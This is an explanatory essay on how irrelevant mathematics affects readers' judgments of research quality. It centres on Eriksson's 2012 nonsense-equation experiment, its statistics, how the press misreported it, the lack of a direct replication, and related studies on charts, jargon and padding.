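# How irrelevant mathematics and formal notation affect judgments of an argument's quality

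## What counts as irrelevant mathematics in an argument?

Irrelevant mathematics is an equation, theorem or piece of notation that has no bearing on the conclusion it accompanies. Economists, sociologists and philosophers use equations to state an assumption exactly, derive a consequence or summarise data, but an irrelevant equation does none of these. Interest in how readers respond to irrelevant mathematics owes much to *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), which found that people with postgraduate degrees on average rated research more highly when its abstract contained an equation that made no sense there. The paper's title has become the name for the rise in a text's rated quality when someone adds irrelevant mathematics to it.

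The question matters because most people who must judge a technical argument cannot check all of it. A minister reads the summary of an epidemic model, or a foundation officer weighs a grant proposal with two pages of derivations. Both are lay readers, meaning readers who cannot check the mathematics in question, however educated they are otherwise. To them, a theorem that the whole argument depends on can look much the same as an irrelevant one. They may then give credit for irrelevant mathematics or dismiss a real derivation as showing off. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) pointed out in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that students, journalists and policy-makers increasingly read machine learning papers. Writers in disputes about the risks of advanced AI cite theorems about rational choice and power-seeking. Those theorems are not nonsense equations, so a finding about nonsense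 equations does not by itself count against anyone who cites them.

### One claim, three pieces of mathematics

Suppose a consultant writes a report for a company concluding that working from home raises output. The evidence is a handful of interviews in which managers praise their home-based staff. The consultant thinks the report looks thin, so he or she adds some mathematics.

One draft adds the formula T = 2π√(L/g) to the report's case for home working. For small swings, the formula correctly gives the time a pendulum of length L takes to swing out and back under gravity g, but it has no bearing on home working. A reader could delete it, or replace the square root with a cube root, and the case would be exactly as strong. Deleting a formula to see whether the argument weakens is a better test of relevance than asking whether the formula is true, since a true formula can be irrelevant.

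In another draft, the consultant gives a proof that working from home raises output. An office worker works h hours a day and produces p units an hour, so daily output is h × p. The consultant assumes that at home the same worker spends s extra hours working, taken from former commuting time, where s is greater than zero, and that hourly output at home, q, is no lower than p. Output at home is then (h + s) × q, which is at least (h + s) × p and therefore more than h × p.

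The consultant's proof is valid and on the subject, but it assumes that working at home adds half an hour to the working day and that the worker keeps the same pace. At 10 units an hour, an eight-hour day produces 80 units and the longer day at home produces 85. If the pace at home slips to 9 units an hour, the total drops to 76.5. The break-even pace is 80 divided by 8.5, or about 9.4 units an hour, so a slowdown of about 6 per cent cancels the gain. Whether people slow down at home is a question of fact that algebra can't settle. This is insufficient mathematics, which is correct and on the subject but proves less than the conclusion needs. The consultant has proved that output rises if both assumptions hold, but the report states the conclusion without those conditions.

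Mathematics counts as supporting if the conclusion would be less well supported without it. Suppose the consultant persuades the company's call centre to assign 200 agents by lot, 100 to work from home for three months and 100 to stay in the office. The agents at home complete an average of 84 calls a day and those in the office 80. A sceptic will object that the draw may have sent the quicker agents home. The consultant can answer with a calculation. If agents typically differ from the average by about ten calls a day, and home working makes no difference, a draw of this size would produce a gap of four calls or more only about once in two hundred times. Without that calculation, the objection would be unanswered.

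These distinctions rest on an older one from informal logic, the study of arguments in everyday language. Under the criteria in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, which go back to the logicians Johnson and Blair, a premise is relevant if it gives any support to the conclusion and sufficient if it gives enough support to warrant accepting the conclusion. The pendulum formula is irrelevant. The commuting theorem is relevant, since a reader learns from it which two facts to find out, but it is not sufficient.

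Whether a piece of mathematics is insufficient or supporting depends on the claim it is used for and the other evidence in the argument. The call-centre calculation supports the claim that home working raised output in that call centre over those three months, but it is insufficient for the claim that home working raises output in general, including for teachers and bricklayers. The commuting theorem can change from insufficient to supporting if someone measures hourly pace at home and finds it unchanged, and also finds that people work during part of the time they save. The theorem then links those measurements to the conclusion.

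Real papers are seldom as clear-cut as the pendulum example. Lipton and Steinhardt criticized "mathiness", a term they took from the economist Paul Romer for writing that mixes formal and informal claims and leaves room for slippage between them. They objected, among other things, to spurious theorems, which lend authority to a paper without supporting its main claims. Steinhardt admitted to an example that comes close to irrelevant mathematics. An earlier paper by Steinhardt had discussed "staged strong Doeblin chains", a notion from the theory of random processes, although it had limited relevance to the paper's algorithm.

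Lipton and Steinhardt's best-known example of a spurious theorem comes from the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for adjusting a neural network during training. The paper included a theorem that Adam converges on convex problems, where a search that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck above the lowest point. But the paper was about neural networks, and training them is not a convex problem. The theorem looks more like insufficient support than irrelevant mathematics, because good behaviour on easy problems is at least some reason to try a method on hard ones. Its proof also turned out to be wrong, which is a separate fault. Lipton and Steinhardt also object to a common use of the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no learning method beats another on average over all possible problems. Researchers often cite it to excuse methods without guarantees, although it does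 not rule out learning methods that have them.

### Quality, force and belief

A study of how mathematics affects readers can measure at least three quantities. Rated quality is the mark a reader gives the text or the research behind it. Eriksson measured this on a scale from 0 to 100, but did not measure belief in the conclusions. Felt force is how compelling the argument seems to the reader. Belief change is how much reading the argument changes how likely the reader thinks the conclusion is. To measure it, researchers must either ask for readers' opinions before and after reading, or compare people who read different versions.

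A headline such as "equations make arguments more convincing" can blur the differences between rating an argument highly, finding it forceful and changing one's beliefs because of it. What people believe depends on what they already knew and how far they trust the source, as well as on the merits of the text. The pendulum formula might lift a manager's mark for the consultant's report from 70 to 75 without changing the manager's belief that home working raises output, if the manager was already 90 per cent sure of it. Another manager might find the argument forceful but remain unconvinced, having watched output fall in a previous job. A badly typed email with the call-centre figures in it could change a reader's mind even if the reader still thought it was a poor piece of writing.

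The measures are also related to each other. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41, after allowing for noise in the measurements, between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude towards what it advocated. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) This moderate correlation is of limited use here because it compares different people. Enthusiasts for home working will tend to give a report on the subject high marks and agree with it, while doubters will tend to give it low marks and disagree. Those tendencies alone would produce a sizeable correlation. If adding an equation then raised every reader's mark by five points and changed nobody's attitude, the correlation would stay exactly the same. The result therefore gives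 some reason to expect marks and attitudes to go together, but very little evidence that a change to the text which raises marks will also shift attitudes.

Researchers often try to explain such ratings by processing fluency, how easy a text feels to read and understand. In *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, Fort and Shulman (2024) compare it to leaving an exam, when people judge how well they did by how easy the exam felt and are sometimes wrong. The feeling of ease or difficulty can come from the content or from something incidental, such as a poor print font. In their review, Schwarz et al. (2021) conclude that people are better at noticing the feeling than at identifying its source.

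### How to read the numbers

Experiments on readers use two basic designs. In a between-group design, different people see different versions, and the researcher compares the groups' averages. *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025) gives the example of James Lind, the naval surgeon who in 1747 split twelve sailors with scurvy into pairs and gave each pair a different remedy. In a within-person design, each person sees every version in turn, and the researcher compares that person's responses across versions.

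In an invented example, five readers each give a mark out of 100 to two equally good texts, one with an irrelevant equation and one without.

| Reader | Without equation | With equation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 46 | +6 |
| B | 55 | 57 | +2 |
| C | 60 | 68 | +8 |
| D | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| E | 80 | 84 | +4 |
| Average | 62 | 66 | +4 |

The last column shows each reader's rating advantage, which is their rating of the text with the added equation minus their rating of the text without it. Reader A is harsh and reader E is generous, but comparing each reader only with themselves removes that difference and leaves a fairly steady rise. If the same ten ratings had come from ten different people, five for each text, the averages would still be 62 and 66. But the ratings for each text range over some forty points, so swapping one harsh reader for a lenient one could erase the gap.

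A within-person study is more precise, but List explains that it needs further assumptions: everyone must stay to the end, responses must not drift with time, and the effect of one treatment must not carry over to the next. With texts, the main concern is carryover, because someone who has just read a page with an equation on it may find the next page thin by comparison. Schwarz et al. report that feelings of ease or difficulty affect judgment more when they change from one item to the next, which suggests that side-by-side ratings could exaggerate the effect on a person who reads a single text. On the other hand, List observes that people in within-person experiments often behave more rationally, because they have something to compare with. It is not obvious in advance which tendency is stronger for equations.

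Studies also use different scales, so a four-point rise out of 100 can't be compared directly with a rise of a third of a point out of seven. Researchers therefore use a standardised effect size, the difference between means divided by a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of the scores from their average). The marks in the table have a standard deviation of about 15.5, so the effect is 4 divided by 15.5, or 0.26. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these values arbitrary and notes that an effect of 0.1 would matter a great deal if it were a reliable fall in suicides.

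A researcher with within-person data may instead divide by the standard deviation of the *differences*, which is only about 3.2 in the table. The same marks then give an effect size of about 1.3, five times as large. Lakens treats both methods as legitimate for different purposes, so anyone comparing two studies needs to know which one each study used.

The average comes from only five readers, and another five would have given a somewhat different one. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. For the average rating advantage in the table, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 7.9 points. If the marks had come from ten separate people, it would run from about −19 to 27. Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025), in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, explain that if researchers repeated an experiment many times and computed an interval each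 time, 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true value. This does not mean that the true value has a 95 per cent chance of lying between 0.1 and 7.9. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found that every group misread statistical results, including researchers and statisticians.

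When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, which is weaker than evidence that there is none. An interval from −19 to 27 is also compatible with a rise of ten points, and a study with an interval this wide needed more readers to distinguish between these possibilities.

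## What did the 2012 experiment with a meaningless equation find?

Kimmo Eriksson moved in mid-career from pure mathematics to social science and cultural studies. In sociology and evolutionary anthropology, Eriksson kept finding uses of mathematics that seemed illegitimate. Some authors used it to make a point that simple logic would have made better, or treated the properties of a model as properties of the world. Others seemed to include it to look impressive. Reviewers in pure mathematics will not tolerate a paragraph whose meaning is obscure, but Eriksson suspected that reviewers in other fields might.

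In 1996, the physicist Alan Sokal got a deliberately nonsensical article into the journal *Social Text*. His hoax was aimed at scholars who are sceptical of science, whereas Eriksson was complaining about fields that admire the tools of science uncritically. Eriksson acknowledged that these impressions might be biased, and that engineers and natural scientists might be impressed just as easily, and so ran an experiment. Eriksson predicted that readers from the humanities and social sciences would tend to rate research more highly if it included meaningless mathematics, but that readers from mathematics, natural science and technology would not.

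### Two abstracts and a borrowed sentence

Eriksson recruited 200 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The advertisement asked for people with a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research reports, and offered 50 cents for about five minutes' work. Of the participants, 88 per cent reported a master's degree and 12 per cent a PhD. About a third said they had read more than 100 research reports, and 12 per cent fewer than ten.

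The questionnaire explained that conference organisers often choose papers based on short abstracts. Each participant then read two abstracts and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Both came from well-cited papers in good journals, and non-specialists could follow them. One, from *Risk and reciprocity in Meriam food sharing* (Bliege Bird, Bird and colleagues, 2002), tested whether foragers in the Torres Strait share food as insurance against bad days. The size of a catch predicted sharing well, but its riskiness predicted it poorly. The other, from *The Mark of a Criminal Record* (Pager, 2003), described matched pairs of people applying for real entry-level jobs and reported that a criminal record was a major barrier.

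Every participant saw one abstract as published and the other with an extra sentence at the end. The sentence announced that a mathematical model "is developed to describe sequential effects", and gave this equation in brackets:

Tₚₚ = T₀ − fT₀d² − fTₚd

The sentence came from a psychology paper, *Automatic Aftereffects in Two-Choice Reaction Time* by Soetens, Deboeck and Hueting (1984). In its experiments, people respond to one of two signals, P or Q. Processing a signal speeds up the next response if the same signal is repeated immediately, and the equation gives the processing time after two Ps in a row. T₀ is the neutral processing time, Tₚ the time after a single P, f the strength of the speed-up and d the factor by which it decays before the next signal. (Both papers print d with a subscript f.) Neither of the two abstracts in the 2012 experiment mentions sequential effects or anything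 else that these symbols could reasonably stand for.

Eriksson's version of the equation also differs from the original. Soetens and colleagues divide by d, which is greater than one, so that the speed-up fades, whereas Eriksson's version multiplies by d. With f = 0.5 and d = 3, the values that Soetens and colleagues use as an illustration, and a neutral time of 300 milliseconds, the original gives 242 milliseconds after two Ps and Eriksson's version gives about −1,400 milliseconds. The two agree only if d in Eriksson's version means the fraction of the speed-up that survives. Since the added sentence defined none of its symbols, no participant could have noticed the difference.

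### How swapping the abstracts cancels their differences

One abstract may have been better than the other, or more interesting to participants. Eriksson counterbalanced for this by randomly assigning 100 participants to a version with the equation in the food-sharing abstract and the other 100 to a version with it in the jobs abstract. The main measure was each participant's rating advantage.

Suppose readers would rate the plain food-sharing abstract 70 on average and the plain jobs abstract 60, and the equation adds 5 to either. In the group that sees the equation in the food-sharing abstract, the abstract with the equation has an average advantage of 75 − 60 = 15. In the other group, its advantage is 65 − 70 = −5. The average of these two figures is 5, the amount the equation added, because the ten-point gap between the abstracts raises one figure and lowers the other equally. Any benefit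 from being read first also cancels, because the two versions of the questionnaire differed only in which abstract contained the extra sentence.

The cancellation depends on the two groups being the same size. The whole sample was split evenly, but random assignment does not guarantee an even split within each field, such as among the 16 people with medical degrees. If ten of them had been in the first group and six in the second, the invented figures above would give an average of 7.5 instead of 5. Eriksson's main statistical test accounts for uneven splits, but the simple averages for each field do not.

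### The results

On average, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without.

| Field of degree | Readers | Average rating advantage | Standard deviation | Effect size | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | 19.2 | −0.07 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | 16.0 | 0.19 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 21.2 | 0.31 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
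| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 23.3 | 0.60 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 21.0 | 0.22 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The last two columns are not in Eriksson's paper, but they can be calculated from the other columns. The effect sizes use the standard deviation of the differences between each reader's two ratings. The interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of readers, which is about 1.5 for the whole sample.

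An effect size of 0.22 is small by the usual convention. If the rating advantages followed a bell curve, about 59 per cent of readers preferred the abstract with the equation, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the equation had no effect. Converting the effect size for comparison with a study that gave different texts to different people requires the spread of the ratings themselves. The paper does not report that spread, but the Society for Judgment and Decision Making (2012) posted a data file alongside the article.

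Eriksson tested the results with an analysis of variance, which checks whether averages differ by more than the variation among individuals would explain. The equation's overall advantage was statistically significant (F(1,192) = 8.7, p = 0.004). If the equation had made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur about four times in a thousand. The advantage also varied with the field of the reader's degree (F(3,192) = 4.2, p = 0.006), although field accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the table. Much of the rest presumably comes from readers liking one piece of research better than the other.

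The rating advantage of the abstract with the equation over the one without it did not depend significantly on which abstract had the equation (F(1,192) = 1.8, p = 0.18), nor did this vary significantly by field (p = 0.26). Eriksson concludes from the first result that the equation helped both abstracts about equally, but the same result could also occur if it helped only one. For example, if readers would rate the food-sharing abstract 60 and the jobs abstract 65 without the equation, and the equation added 10 to the first and nothing to the second, the advantage would be 70 − 65 = 5 in one group and 65 − 60 = 5 in the other. Ruling this out would require comparing each abstract's average ratings with and without the equation, which the paper does not report.

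Experience of reading research did not seem to reduce the effect. People who had read more than 100 research reports showed it at least as strongly as those who had read between 10 and 100, and adjusting for experience did not change the main results. But the paper gives no separate figures for these groups, so it is hard to judge how reliable the comparison is.

The largest advantage, 13.9 points, came from the 31 people in the catch-all category, whom the prediction did not cover. The gap between this group and the humanities and social science group is 7.3 points, with an interval from about −2 to 17, so it would be rash to conclude that teachers are especially easy to impress. The overall result still depends heavily on these 31 people. Without them, the average advantage falls to 3.0 points, with an interval from about 0 to 6. There is no good reason to exclude them, but this dependence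 makes the result less secure than its p-value suggests.

### Are medical readers immune?

Eriksson lists medicine in the abstract among the fields where the effect did not appear, but writes in the discussion that it appeared only outside mathematics, science and technology. It is therefore unclear whether the effect appeared in medicine.

The data can't show whether medical readers resemble the scientists or the humanities and social science group. With 16 medical readers, the interval for their effect runs from −5.5 to 11.5, which includes both zero and the 6.6 points found in the humanities and social sciences. Their effect was 4.3 points above the scientists' (interval about −5 to 14) and 3.6 points below the humanities and social science group's (interval about −13 to 6). Even if the true effect among medical readers were 6.6 points, a sample of 16 with this much scatter would produce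 a statistically significant result only about one time in three. Raising that to four times in five would take about 50 medical readers.

The evidence on mathematicians, scientists and engineers is better. The upper end of their interval is 3.3 points, so an effect as large as 6.6 points is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

### Was it the equation?

The added sentence made the abstract longer, introduced a claim that the researchers had developed a model, and included an equation. Eriksson did not include a control sentence that was equally irrelevant but had no mathematics, such as "A descriptive framework is developed to account for sequential effects." If that sentence had also raised ratings by 4.7 points, the equation would not explain the increase. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the whole sentence, but cannot separate the effect of the equation from that of the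 technical-sounding words around it. A commenter on *Prestigious nonsense, tendentious frames*, a post about the experiment on the linguistics blog Language Log, suspected that the word "model" had raised the ratings.

The claim about a model, if true, would be a reason to think better of the research. Another commenter on Language Log pointed out that abstracts in some fields are teasers, which promise a result without explaining how the authors got it. A reader might think it odd to fit such a model to job applications but assume that the paper explained how, and that referees had checked it. The food-sharing abstract already mentioned a "risk reduction reciprocity" model, so a second model would not have looked very strange there. The sentence was irrelevant to the research, but participants could not easily be sure of that without access to the full papers.

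The experiment also cannot show whether the equation raised one rating or lowered the other, because every participant saw one abstract with the equation and one without, and nobody rated two plain abstracts. Some readers may have marked the plain abstract down because it looked less substantial beside the other. Reviewers of conference submissions routinely make such comparisons, so the design suits the situation that the questionnaire described, but not that of someone reading a single report.

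Eriksson used one equation and two abstracts, both from social science. The interval of 1.8 to 7.6 points accounts for chance variation in who was recruited, but not for the choice of texts. A shorter equation or a chemistry abstract might have given a different result, and recruiting more people to read the same two abstracts would not show whether that is so. Participants also rated the abstracts on importance and interest, among other things, but the paper reports only the results for quality.

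### Who were the readers?

The only evidence of participants' degrees was their own report, and the advertisement they had answered stated which qualifications were wanted. Chandler and Paolacci (2017), in *Lie for a Dime*, ran four studies on Mechanical Turk and found that a substantial number of people misrepresent themselves to meet such requirements. The problem is worst when few people qualify. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 workers who see an advertisement have a postgraduate degree. If all of them sign up, and so do 5 per cent of the other 900, then 45 of the 145 participants are impostors, or nearly a third, even though the great majority of workers were honest.

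Nobody knows what proportion of Eriksson's sample gave false answers. False answers about fields would tend to reduce the differences between them, so they are not an obvious explanation for the gap between scientists and the rest, but they make it less certain that the results describe people with postgraduate degrees. Someone skimming two abstracts for 50 cents may also give an equation less thought than a paid reviewer would.

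Even when participants report their field honestly, it is only a rough guide to their mathematical skill. The humanities and social science category groups economists, many of whom use equations daily, with historians, most of whom do not. Eriksson presumes that people without mathematical skills find it hard to evaluate meaningless mathematics, but acknowledges that the experiment did not test this and that something other than training may explain the difference between the groups. One possibility is that the abstracts were closer to the social scientists' own subject than to the engineers'. Engineers might have paid less attention to both abstracts, or might have thought a model was out of place in that kind of research. Later researchers had to measure mathematical training directly to find out whether it matters.

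### How the press told it

The result spread quickly through blogs and magazines, some of which misreported it. Improbable Research's *Non-Math Academics Tend to Be Impressed by Equations* (2012) wrongly described the participants as academics, and a news item about the study on the mathematics blog The Aperiodical called them scholars from different fields. Improbable Research also said that "any equation can be impressive" to them, although Eriksson had tested only one. Drum (2012), in *How Technical Sounding Nonsense Can Boost Your Career Prospects*, wrote that half the participants saw the original abstracts and half saw the altered ones, but every participant saw one of each. Drum also reported a significant rise among medical readers, which is the opposite of what the abstract of Eriksson's paper says and no better supported by the data.

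Participants with degrees in mathematics, science and technology rated abstracts containing the meaningless equation only 1.3 points lower on average, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Eriksson never asked participants whether they had noticed anything wrong, so this result doesn't establish that they "weren't fooled", as Plus' *The nonsense maths effect* (2013) claims. Recognising the equation as nonsense would have given them a reason to mark the abstract down. They may have spotted the nonsense and forgiven it, or skipped the sentence altogether.

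Some readers objected at the time. One commenter on Language Log thought the paper was an attempt to prove a stereotype with sloppy research. Another suggested that bloggers liked the story because they could use it in the quarrel between the hard and soft sciences. The linguist Mark Liberman, who runs the blog, defended a modest reading, that irrelevant mathematics can *sometimes* impress people who don't understand it. In a January 2013 post about Eriksson on the site Good Authority, the writer also called the participants scholars at first. After commenters pointed out where the participants had come from, the writer withdrew the word in a postscript and called the experiment "at best a pilot study" for drawing deeper conclusions about academia.

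## Has the effect been found again, and in which readers?

No direct replication of Eriksson's experiment is known as of late 2026, though one may exist, since many replications go unpublished and no index covers them all. The evidence on whether the nonsense-math effect is real therefore comes from studies of how often such results replicate, and from experiments in which researchers added something other than an equation to a text.

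### The missing replication

A direct replication repeats a study's method and materials with new participants. FORRT, a network of researchers who promote open science, keeps an online atlas of such attempts. In November 2026, its page for *Judgment and Decision Making*, the journal that published Eriksson's paper, listed 17 studies, but not Eriksson's. Only five had a replication on record, of which one succeeded, two failed and two gave mixed results.

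The atlas must be missing a good deal. *How to Teach Open Science Principles in the Undergraduate Curriculum* (Jekel, Fiedler and colleagues, 2019) describes a project at the University of Hagen in Germany in which students repeated published experiments for their theses. They had completed more than 80 replications, mostly of studies from the journal that published Eriksson's experiment. His experiment would have been easy to run, since it needs only a short questionnaire. But the project's participants were German-speaking students, few of whom would have had the postgraduate degree that Eriksson required, and the instructors avoided studies that depend on a special sample. Jekel and colleagues also cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of student projects are never published, so a replication could exist in an unpublished thesis.

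Without a replication, the best guide is how similar findings have fared. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences* (*Nature*, 2026), Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields from psychology to economics. The replicators used the original materials where they could, and most recruited enough people to be almost certain of detecting an effect as large as the original. They found a statistically significant result in the same direction for 55 per cent of the claims, or 49 per cent when they gave equal weight to each paper rather than each claim. For about 10 per cent of papers, the result was significant in the opposite direction.

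Someone who knew nothing else about the nonsense-math effect might therefore give a large, faithful replication about an even chance of success. Eriksson's p-value of 0.004 justifies somewhat better odds, because results that only just reach significance are more likely to be flukes. But the overall result depends on 31 people in a catch-all category, which lowers the odds. The base rate is also somewhat uncertain, since Tyner and colleagues compared thirteen definitions of a successful replication and got success rates from 29 to 75 per cent.

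Even effects that replicate tend to be smaller the second time. Among the claims that Tyner and colleagues could express as correlations, the typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, a drop they put at 58 per cent. Some shrinkage is expected when researchers choose positive results to repeat, because chance will have inflated some of those results. If Eriksson's 4.7-point effect shrank by the same proportion, the equation would raise ratings by about 2 points out of 100.

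An effect that small would be hard to detect. If readers' scores varied as much as they did in Eriksson's study, another study with 200 readers would have only about a one in four chance of finding a significant result. Jekel and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that a replication should have 2.5 times as many participants as the original. That would mean 500 readers, and the chance would still be only slightly better than even. Raising it to four in five would take about 900 readers. A student replication that found no significant result with 150 readers would be very weak evidence against the effect.

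### Charts and a chemical formula

The experiments most similar to Eriksson's are by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink, then at Cornell University. In *Blinded with science* (2014), they reported that people thought a drug worked better if its description included a simple chart or a chemical formula.

Participants in their first experiment read that a company had tested a new drug and that the occurrence of the common cold had dropped from 87 to 47 per cent. Half of them also saw a bar chart of the same two figures. The second experiment used a similar description and chart. In the third, participants read about an anti-inflammatory drug, with or without its chemical formula. Most of the results below come from Tal's own account in The Jury Expert, *Looks like science must be true* (2015). The exact hours for the formula come from FoodNavigator's *Blinded by science?* (2014).

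| Readers | Addition | What they judged | Without it | With it | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 Mechanical Turk workers | Bar chart | Effectiveness, from 1 to 9 | 6.12 | 6.83 | 0.04 |
| The same 61 | Bar chart | Whether the drug would reduce illness | 68% yes | 97% yes | 0.004 |
| 56 Cornell students | Bar chart | Effectiveness | 4.66 | 5.75 | 0.006 |
| 57 visitors to a shopping mall | Chemical formula | Hours the drug would work | 3.8 | 5.9 | 0.05 |

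Unlike Eriksson, Tal and Wansink measured belief. If their results are sound, decoration can change beliefs as well as marks.

The samples were small, though. The percentages in the second row correspond to 28 of 29 people with the chart and 21 of 31 without it, so eight fewer people saying yes in the chart group would have erased the difference. The 95 per cent confidence intervals start just above zero, and extend to about 1.4 points for the effectiveness ratings in the same experiment and about four hours for the chemical formula. With some 30 people in each group, even a true difference of half a standard deviation would reach significance only about half the time, and three such experiments would all reach it only about one time in eight. Tal and Wansink may have been lucky, the true effect may have been larger than that, or they may have left other results unpublished.

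According to The Journalist's Resource, the second experiment was meant to test whether the chart worked simply by presenting the same information twice. Students who saw the chart were no better at reporting the drop in illness than those who did not, and people who described themselves as visual thinkers were no more affected than others. Tal and Wansink also found that the chart had the same effect whether its vertical axis started at zero or at 50 per cent, which makes the drop look larger.

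The chart seemed to raise ratings more among students who agreed more strongly with the statement "I believe in science" (F(1,51) = 10.1, p = 0.0025). Tal and Wansink concluded that people take a chart as a sign that a claim is scientific, even if they understand the chart and can see that it tells them nothing new. This is a reasonable interpretation, but agreement with a single statement is a crude measure, and fifty-odd students are very few for comparing how strongly different readers respond.

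Wansink's later record has made other researchers warier. Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions* reported that several of Wansink's papers had been retracted, for reasons including duplicated material and unreliable data, and that journals had corrected others. *Blinded with science* was not among the retracted papers at that time. The problems in the other papers make independent evidence more important, though they do not show that *Blinded with science* is wrong.

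In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen (2017) ran four replications of the chart experiment on two online platforms, with 623 participants in total. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less so. They also tested another explanation for the original result, that a chart might help people judge how well the drug worked. The chart seemed to improve understanding, although the effect was probably very small. Dragicevic and Jansen left open the possibility that charts persuade people under some conditions.

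In their account of the four replications, the replicators mention only charts, not any test of the chemical formula. FORRT's entry for *Blinded with science* lists one replication, theirs, with the outcome "failed". That outcome doesn't cover the paper's finding about the formula, which is based on 57 shoppers and a p-value of 0.05 and has no replication listed in the entry.

The chemical formula is more like irrelevant mathematics than the charts are. Each chart repeated figures from the text, but it was about the drug's effectiveness and might have helped someone to see it. Few shoppers could have worked out from a chemical formula how many hours a drug would last. Still, the formula identified the substance, whereas Eriksson's equation had nothing to do with food sharing or job applications. The failure to replicate the chart results is a reason to be cautious about small studies of scientific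 decoration, but it is only indirect evidence about equations.

### Jargon, padding and prestigious names

Technical words might impress readers even without notation. Tal's article in The Jury Expert describes a 2004 study by Haard, Slater and Long in which people read descriptions of unproven health supplements such as shark cartilage. The readers found a description more convincing, and thought the product more beneficial, when it contained terms they could not understand, such as "angiogenesis inhibitor". But an angiogenesis inhibitor stops new blood vessels from growing, so the longer description also made a claim about how the product works, and that claim may have contributed to the effect. Eriksson's added sentence has the same ambiguity because it makes a claim about a model.

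Length alone can also raise ratings. In one of the experiments in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), reviewers and meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of a paper, judged the quality of other people's reviews. Some saw a review as written, and others saw a version that the researchers had padded with useless text. The padded reviews averaged 4.29, compared with 3.73 for the originals. Padding also raised the scores on every specific criterion, most of all on coverage. The effect was about as large among meta-reviewers as among ordinary reviewers, so seniority did not appear to reduce it.

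That result matters for Eriksson's experiment because the abstract with the equation was also the longer one. The padding experiment shows that experienced academic readers can reward useless additions that contain no mathematics, so length may explain some of the 4.7 points. It may not explain all of them, since Eriksson's abstract gained only one sentence, much less than was added to the padded review.

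Eriksson cites earlier studies in which the prestige of an author or institution also affected judgments of research quality, but considers the response to mathematics arguably more of a problem. A famous name, though not part of the research, may be some guide to its quality. An unintelligible sentence is part of what the reader is supposed to judge and should, if anything, count against the research.

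### Does mathematical training protect readers?

In Eriksson's experiment, the average rating advantage from adding a nonsense equation was 7.9 points higher among readers from the humanities and social sciences than among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology (95 per cent confidence interval about 1 to 14). This difference is consistent with mathematical training protecting people from nonsense equations, but does not establish it.

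The readers had chosen their own degrees, so the gap between fields may not come from training. An 18-year-old who picks physics over history may already be better at algebra, less intimidated by symbols and quicker to call something nonsense. If those differences explain the gap, the physicist would have dismissed the equation before attending any lectures, and a calculus course would not help the historian. Eriksson called for research on whether more training in mathematics reduces the bias when all other things are equal.

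Measuring readers' numeracy would be better than asking for their degree, because some historians are good with numbers and some biologists are not. But even if numerate readers did better, numeracy might not be the reason. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition", may both take more mathematics courses and read abstracts more carefully.

A more informative study would test the same students before and after a mathematics course, along with similar students taking some other course. In an invented example, the average rating advantage might fall from 7 points to 3 among the mathematics students and from 7 to 6 among the others. The one-point fall in the second group might come from being a year older and having read more research. The other three points of the mathematics students' four-point fall would be a fair estimate of the course's effect,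 provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Assigning students to the courses at random would make that assumption much safer.

Such a course may not help with an equation like Eriksson's. Spotting the problem takes hardly any mathematics, since a careful historian could notice the undefined symbols and the unexplained "sequential effects". But a mathematician may have the confidence to blame the sentence, while a historian may blame his or her own education. If so, a brief warning that authors sometimes include pointless equations might help as much as a term of calculus.

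Respecting science is different from being able to check it, and may have the opposite effect. In Tal and Wansink's second experiment, people who believed more strongly in science responded more to charts. Tal reports the same pattern in a later study from the same laboratory, with 111 participants, two versions of the chart and a group that saw no chart. One version raised the average rating of the drug's effectiveness from 6.18 to 7.18. The charts had more effect on people who said they had a stronger scientific background, the opposite of what Eriksson's results would suggest. They also had more effect on people who found the information less clear.

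Those findings come from the laboratory whose main chart result failed to replicate, so they deserve little weight by themselves. Better evidence that trust in science can mislead people comes from *Misplaced trust* (O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin, 2021), which reports four preregistered experiments (with plans recorded in advance) on 1,991 people in the United States. The researchers presented participants with false claims and concluded that trust in science can foster belief in pseudoscience. They also reported benefits from critical evaluation. The experiments tested pseudoscientific claims, not equations, but they make it more plausible that people who respect science are sometimes more easily impressed by things that look scientific.

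If respect for mathematics and the ability to check it both matter, a science degree could have two opposing effects. A chemist may respect equations more than a historian does, but also be better at noticing when one is out of place. These effects might roughly cancel out, which would explain the near-zero average that Eriksson found among scientists. The readers most at risk would then be those who greatly respect mathematics but have little ability to check it. Eriksson recorded only participants' degrees and reading experience, so the experiment cannot test this idea.

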